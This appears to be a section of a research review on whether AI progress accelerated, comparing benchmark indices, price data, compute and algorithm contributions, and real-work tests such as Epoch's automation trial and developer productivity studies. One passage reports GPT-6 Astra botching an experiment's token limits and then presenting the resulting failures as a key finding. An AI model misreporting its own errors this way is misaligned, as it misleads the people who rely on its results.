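### Which term sped up?

Faster growth in training computation probably does not explain the acceleration. *METR time horizons now 10x year* cites an estimate that training computation had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and argues that progress sped up without faster growth in computing costs. That leaves algorithms and spending per task as the main candidate causes of any real acceleration.

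The case for algorithms is that reinforcement learning was a new and cheap way to improve models. A developer can very quickly expand something that takes 1% of its budget. Suppose a model's initial training costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. Raising spending on reinforcement learning to 10 adds only 9% to the total, and raising it to 100 nearly doubles the total. The next tenfold increase, to 1,000, would multiply the total by 5.5.

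By that reasoning, the speed-up should fade once reinforcement learning takes a large share of training compute, which the post forecast for 2026 or 2027. The period when reinforcement learning used little compute may already have been ending in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as initial training for OpenAI's o3, and between 10% and 100% as much for xAI's Grok 4, released three months later.

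The slowdown had not appeared by mid-2026. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stayed straight through Claude Fable 5 in June. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 214 minutes for GPT-5 eight months earlier, which implies a doubling time of less than four months.

How much of the speed-up came from spending per task is much less certain. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues measured how far gains on three benchmarks went with higher costs between April 2024 and November 2025, almost exactly the period of faster growth. If the same shares applied to the ECI, they would leave the following:

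| Benchmark that supplies the share | Share of gain associated with higher cost | What remains of 15.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 48% | 8.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 19% | 12.5 |
| Mock AIME | 15% | 13.1 |

The slope before the break was 8.3 points a year. Holding cost constant removes the whole acceleration if we use the share from GPQA Diamond, but leaves most of it if we use the share from either of the other two benchmarks. None of the three results is a proper estimate, because the calculation assumes that spending per task added nothing before 2024 and applies a share from a single test to a broad index. METR's data are more consistent with the smaller shares, since capping spending at a small fraction of human cost barely slowed the growth of its time horizons.

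### Did the tests change instead?

The ECI and METR's time horizons both show a change of pace in 2024, but they could share a flaw. The benchmarks shifted towards multi-step reasoning at about that time, and an index can record such a shift as faster progress.

The way the scale is fitted could add to the effect. Ho and colleagues penalise large values in their fit, which may make the steepest benchmarks look less steep than they are. On a benchmark with a true slope of 0.21, going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability. If the fit gives it a slope of 0.16, the same rise in scores counts as 17 points. The fit would therefore exaggerate progress if newer benchmarks are steeper than older ones. But the penalty is small, so the distortion may be small too.

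A similar argument applies to METR's suite, which combines very short software tasks with longer ones. If success on the longer tasks rises more sharply with ability, steady improvement will look faster once models reach them. However, the timing fits poorly, because GPT-4 already had a time horizon of several minutes in March 2023, about a year before the supposed break.

Economists have tested whether mismeasurement explains the productivity slowdown. They checked whether the error grew when productivity growth slowed, whether it was large enough to account for the slowdown, and whether the slowdown was worse where measurement was worse. The same checks give mixed results for mismeasurement as an explanation of the speed-up in AI progress.

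The mix of tests in the ECI changed in 2024, so the timing of the acceleration is consistent with an artefact. Its size is harder to explain this way. A false acceleration of 7 points a year would have added about 12 points to the best models' scores by the end of 2025, more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues checked for developers training towards particular tests, they found an effect of only about 3 points on the same scale. The change in the mix of tests would have to account for most of the rest, but nobody has a comparable estimate of its effect.

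The pattern across tests fits both explanations. Progress sped up in mathematics and programming, and both the new training methods and many of the new tests focused on those subjects.

WeirdML is more informative, because it is a single benchmark whose results span the supposed break. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts its scores into task lengths, which double about every five months over the whole period from June 2023 to February 2026. Its table of models shows a change of level:

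| Period | Models | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 minutes to 1.9 hours | 5.3 months |
| June to September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview | 1.9 to 6.2 hours | 1.8 months |
| September 2024 to February 2026 | o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.2 to 37.7 hours | 6.5 months |

The time horizon on WeirdML more than tripled when the first reasoning models arrived, then grew no faster than before. The early estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for GPT-4 runs from 4 to 51 minutes), and Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools make it unlike the work developers trained for. Still, the data are stronger evidence of a real jump in 2024 than of a lasting increase in the growth rate.

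### How well can an analyst detect an acceleration?

Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated models whose capability suddenly began to grow two, four or eight times as fast. They generated benchmark scores for these models, fitted the capability scale to the scores and looked for a break. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if every model accelerated. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

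The method also raises many false alarms. When the simulated models improved at a constant rate, it still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one in ten of the periods an analyst checks contains a real acceleration, and the method detects every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be real.

On real scores, the method showed growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. The ratio of 1.95 is just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues set for detecting an acceleration. Missing it so narrowly is little evidence for or against an acceleration, because the threshold is arbitrary and the interval around Epoch's similar ratio is wide.

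The simulations test whether noise can hide a break or produce a false one, but not whether a change in benchmarks can produce a false one. The simulated benchmarks get harder at a steady rate and all follow the logistic curve that the fit assumes, while real benchmarks may not.

Epoch AI also notes that a real acceleration might be gradual, while its method looks for a single sudden break. The difference matters for forecasts because a smoothly accelerating curve implies that progress will keep speeding up.

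These limits matter because developers have begun to use such indices in safety assessments. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes how Anthropic built its own version from internal and external benchmarks to track progress when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview.

### The halt in the price index

Zhu's index of AI prices shows a slowdown instead. It fell by 0.81 in logs from February to December 2025, then rose by 0.05 from January to July 2026. The 95% interval for the later period runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. If the errors in the two periods are independent, the monthly rates differ by about 2.6 standard errors, so noise from the choice of listings probably doesn't fully explain the halt.

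The fall in quality-adjusted prices could stop because capability grew more slowly, because buyers paid a smaller premium for capability, or because average prices rose.

The timing of new models explains part of the halt. Three months with important launches accounted for 0.48 of the fall in 2025. The other eight months averaged a fall of 0.04 each, and seven months at that rate would have lowered the index by 0.29. That fall is still outside the interval for 2026, so a lack of important launches probably doesn't fully explain the halt.

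Zhu's sample grew from about 28 models in January 2025 to 295 listings in July 2026, which also reduced the effect of each big launch on the index. With equal weights, a cheap and capable new model such as GPT-5 nano would have moved the index far less in 2026 than in 2025, however many customers used it.

A shrinking price premium for capability could explain another part. Under Zhu's main method, one standard deviation of capability added 0.80 to the log price in the first 13-month window and 0.44 in the last. Average capability rose by 0.57 standard deviations in a typical seven months. That gain lowers the index by 0.45 at the first premium and by 0.25 at the last. The remaining gap of 0.30, between a fall of 0.25 and the observed rise, would have to come from slower improvement in the models on sale or from higher prices.

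This explanation depends on the capability scale. Without the six anchor benchmarks that failed Zhu's audit, and with best-guess scores, the premium rose from 0.27 to 0.49. The same gain in capability would then have lowered the index more in 2026 than in 2025.

An end to list-price cuts can't explain the halt, because sellers had made few cuts before it. The matched-model index fell by only about 0.1 during 2025 and by 0.003 in the first seven months of 2026. Hidden discounts are harder to rule out. To keep the prices customers paid falling at the 2025 rate, the average discount would have had to grow from zero to about 43% in seven months. That seems too much for discounts to explain the whole halt, though they could have contributed.

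The halt was in the equally weighted list price of a large and changing set of models, so it is weak evidence about the technology. Over the same months, the best models kept improving at 14 ECI points a year, and the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath dropped sharply in mid-2026.

### Dividing progress between computation and algorithms

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, much as economists estimate total factor productivity. Ho and colleagues use the equation

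C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training computation, k is the value of extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compare models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same methods. They then calculate b for each leading model and measure how fast it rises.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in computation needed for a given capability | Rise in b as a share of 0.55 |
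|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 55% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 47% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 73% |

The last column compares the result with the overall growth of 0.55 units a year, which covers a slightly different set of models, so the shares are rough. If extra computation adds less capability, algorithms must account for more of the growth. The average k gives a sixfold fall a year, but Ho and colleagues put the range at 1- to 50-fold, and the lower end would mean that algorithms contributed nothing.

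*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity (2025)* found a similar split in a very different kind of data, the time people took to do consulting, data analysis and management tasks with the help of various AI models. It attributes 56% of the reduction in time to training computation and 44% to everything else, including users learning to work with AI. Newer models usually also had more training computation, which makes the two effects hard to separate in any dataset, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

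A deeper problem with the split is that some algorithms help only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of an earlier estimate that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra computation it needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold.

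Much larger gains came from replacing LSTMs, an older design for language models, with transformers, which nearly all current models use. The advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. The extrapolated advantage is about 77-fold at the amounts of computation typical of 2017. The paper accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

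The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the figures for large models depend on a long extrapolation. If the pattern holds, though, there is no single correct way to divide progress between computation and algorithms. Suppose a new design is equivalent to 8 times as much computation at small scale and 80 times as much at 100 times that scale. If a developer working at the small scale adopts the design and also increases computation 100-fold, the two changes together are equivalent to 8,000 times the original computation.

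| Order of calculation | Credited to the new design | Credited to computation | Design's share in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design first | 8-fold | 1,000-fold | 23% |
| Computation first | 80-fold | 100-fold | 49% |

The shift from goods to services raised the same difficulty for productivity growth. For AI, the difficulty also affects forecasts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* gives an extreme example in which capability equals computation multiplied by algorithmic quality, but quality above the level of computation has no effect. If computation stops growing at level T, capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become. A forecaster who removed only the contribution from growing computation, and assumed the measured algorithmic gains would continue, would predict too much progress.

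Spending data don't show how the current pace splits into causes either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But that spending also covers serving customers, so its growth doesn't show how fast training runs are growing.

### The terms without an estimate

Exposure to tests is the hardest term to estimate year by year. Estimating it would require scores from each generation of models on public questions and on private questions of the same difficulty. Few benchmarks have both sets of questions, and developers have withdrawn some of the older models.

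Estimating the effect of changes in the test set also requires scores for old and new models on the same tests. Most new benchmarks are too hard for this, because a model from 2023 would score near zero and its ability couldn't be measured precisely. Tests with a wide range of difficulty would work better.

Analysts can calculate the effect of saturation from an assumed curve, but the result is least reliable near the maximum score, where they need it most. Spending per task is easier to estimate where evaluators publish token counts and prices, but good price data go back only to 2024, so there is little data from before the speed-up for comparison.

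Even the terms researchers have estimated are too uncertain to explain a change of pace. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms add 0.1 to 0.5 units a year at fixed computation, which is equivalent to about 2 to 12 ECI points. That range is wider than the acceleration of 2024, which was about 7 points a year.

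## Do benchmark trends agree with evidence from outside benchmarks?

The ECI and METR's time horizons both show rapid progress, but they may agree partly because they share faults, such as bias from training models on tasks that a computer can check. Suppose four indices each have an independent error of about 3 points a year, and this training also makes all four overstate progress by 3 points a year. Averaging them reduces the typical independent error to about 1.5 points but leaves the shared error at 3 points. Detecting a shared error requires other kinds of evidence, such as whether an employer would accept a model's work.

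### Work at Epoch

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on work that its own staff do, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

An October round with earlier models used 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. According to *The Epoch Brief*, each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no human help. Epoch graded the work against a rubric of requirements it would also apply to a person. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on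 average.

Epoch would have rejected or revised the AI's work on every task if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% figure does not mean that AI could do 65% of the work. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each. It meets all ten about 1% of the time if that chance is 65%, 35% if it is 90%, and 90% if it is 99%. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model can improve steadily for a long time before an employer can use its work unchecked.

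Some of the mistakes were also hard to spot. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, a mistake that someone could have noticed only by checking the set-up.

The test is small and covers one research organisation, so it is weak evidence about other workplaces. Epoch also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. This is the same kind of selection that lowered early scores on Humanity's Last Exam. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the test even as Epoch automates more of its work.

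Anson Ho, first author on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried something similar in February 2026 with tasks from his own job. The models failed all of them. Claude Opus 4.5's draft of an article looked passable at first, but Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. He gave a 5% chance, in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, that a model would write a publishable article by the end of 2026, even with two rounds of comments, and 50% by around late 2028 or early 2029.

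### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It contains 240 freelance projects, worth about $600 on average, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

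The highest AI automation rate for freelance jobs rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Claude Fable 5 reached the higher figure in July 2026, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

The success rate rose more than sixfold in eight months, from 2.5% to 16.1%, which is a gain of 2.0 in log-odds. The ECI trend of 14 points a year implies a gain of 9.3 points over the same period. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, where each point adds 0.21 to the log-odds, that would also be a gain of about 2.0. So low automation rates don't contradict the ECI trend.

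They do not confirm it either. Nobody has measured how steep the Remote Labor Index is on the ECI scale. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the new results came from newer models in stronger agent software, so some of the gain may come from the software.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on professional work from many occupations. Claude Opus 5 led one version, GDPval-AA v2, with an Elo rating of 1861 in summer 2026, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. The rating only compares Claude Opus 5 with other models, so it doesn't show whether an employer would accept the work.

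The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that Claude Fable 5 led on AA-Briefcase, another benchmark of knowledge work, but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored even 50%.

Such benchmarks still differ from ordinary jobs in ways that bias scores in both directions. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* reports that reviewers made sure freelance tasks had complete instructions and materials. Employees often have to find out what a client wants, so complete instructions probably make scores too high. APEX-Agents, which is based on the work of investment bankers, consultants and lawyers, includes irrelevant files to imitate a real computer. But its designers also used AI to make the tasks harder, which lowers scores, and Epoch could not tell how unrepresentative the tasks had become.

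The choice of occupations also affects a benchmark's trend. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by economic size, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and law. Testing these fields is a sensible way to find where the best models are most useful, but a trend on those tasks would probably overstate the change in the average job.

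### What software developers produce

The best field evidence comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests (proposed code changes). By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

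AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their estimates depend on the comparison:

| Estimate | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Raw change from early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09-fold |
| Gain at April 2026 levels of AI use, without monthly controls | 1.72-fold |
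| The same, with monthly controls (main estimate) | 1.46-fold |
| Average gain after adoption, compared only with developers not yet using AI | 1.14- to 1.18-fold, not clearly different from none |

The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed stayed flat. But each reviewer handled about twice as many, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The count of pull requests reflects the faster coding but not the extra work for reviewers or the drop in human review.

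METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice its estimate for Opus 4.5, yet after either release, output at the company rose no more among AI users than among non-users. This is only weak evidence that the benchmark gains were useless, because just 36 developers were still working without AI after Opus 4.6 came out. The comparison also misses any benefit that reached both groups, for example through automated code review.

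A real increase in coding activity may lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Such a gap could arise if, for example, coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The total time would then fall by 23%, enough for 30% more releases. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

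Randomised trials should give clearer answers, but they have become harder to run. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR had trouble repeating the trial in 2026 because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their tasks without AI. Some declined to take part, and others didn't submit tasks they wanted to use AI for. If those are the developers and tasks that benefit most, the repeat trial underestimates the speed-up. The bias grows as AI improves, so a series of trials could show a flat trend while the true benefit was rising.

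### What buyers choose

Customers' spending provides another check. Zhang and colleagues, whose price index uses data from the OpenRouter marketplace, also tracked the revenue shares of 62 leading model versions. The median version lost half of its share within twelve weeks of its launch period and three-quarters within twenty weeks. After a year, it had about 4% of that share left. The models had not changed, and their list prices rarely changed. Newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share.

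Zhang and colleagues predict this decline with a simple formula:

yearly fall in log revenue share = buyers' sensitivity to capability × yearly growth in rivals' capability

A formula that uses capability estimates from benchmark scores matches the average rate of decline across twelve kinds of use. This is good evidence that buyers care about the differences that benchmarks measure, or about something closely related.

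How much customers care about better models depends on the work. In programming, a leading model's share of tokens halved in about nine weeks. In role-play it took seven months, and in translation the share did not decline. Older models may already translate well enough for most customers, so a higher benchmark score matters little to them.

Prices also suggest that buyers value better models. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that Claude Sonnet 4 was among the most heavily used models even though it cost about $1.94 per million tokens, while Qwen 2 7B, a much weaker model, had few users at $0.05. Some of that difference may come from reputation and reliability.

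Revenue shares cannot show how fast AI is improving, though. In the formula, a yearly fall of 3.2 could come from a sensitivity of 2 and capability growth of 1.6 units, or from a sensitivity of 4 and growth of 0.8. OpenRouter's customers can switch models so easily that even a slight improvement may prompt them to. Some may also choose models based on benchmark scores, in which case their purchases are not independent evidence that the scores measure usefulness.

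A version's share can fall while its revenue stays nearly the same, because total revenue is growing. OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned about 8% less than before.

Large companies switch model providers less readily. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a finding that only 11% of enterprise teams changed providers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. These companies also want better models, but a rival's small lead in benchmark scores seldom persuades them to switch.

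### Overstated ability or slow adoption?

AI has had less effect on the wider economy than its benchmark scores might suggest. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the economy, and as of May, seven showed no evidence of it. One explanation is that benchmarks overstate what models can usefully do. Another is that the models are capable enough, but organisations are slow to adopt them and change the work around them.

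In Epoch's test, the models had the task, the context and the tools, but their work was not good enough, so slow adoption cannot explain their failures. The same is true of the roughly 84% of freelance projects that Claude Fable 5 failed. High scores on conventional benchmarks therefore overstate how ready models are to take over whole pieces of work.

The benefit of AI tools also appears to depend on how much developers use them and which code they work on. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output kept rising as they used AI more. The heaviest users produced about three times as much as before, while light users gained nothing, although high productivity may partly explain heavy use. The gain from adopting AI was about 44% in newer code repositories and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant.

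Benchmarks overstate the rate of progress only if the gap between scores and useful work is growing, and none of this evidence shows that it is. Neither Epoch's test nor the Remote Labor Index has used the same tasks and harness for long enough to tell.

A company could separate the two explanations by randomly giving some employees a new model and leaving the rest with last year's. This would avoid METR's recruitment problem because nobody would have to give up AI. If output keeps rising among employees with the old model, slow adoption was holding it back. If employees with the new model take at least as long to finish acceptable work as those with the old one, despite the new model's much higher benchmark scores, the benchmarks overstated the improvement for that work. The company would have to count reviewers' time as well as the employees' own, because faster drafting may only give reviewers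 more to check.
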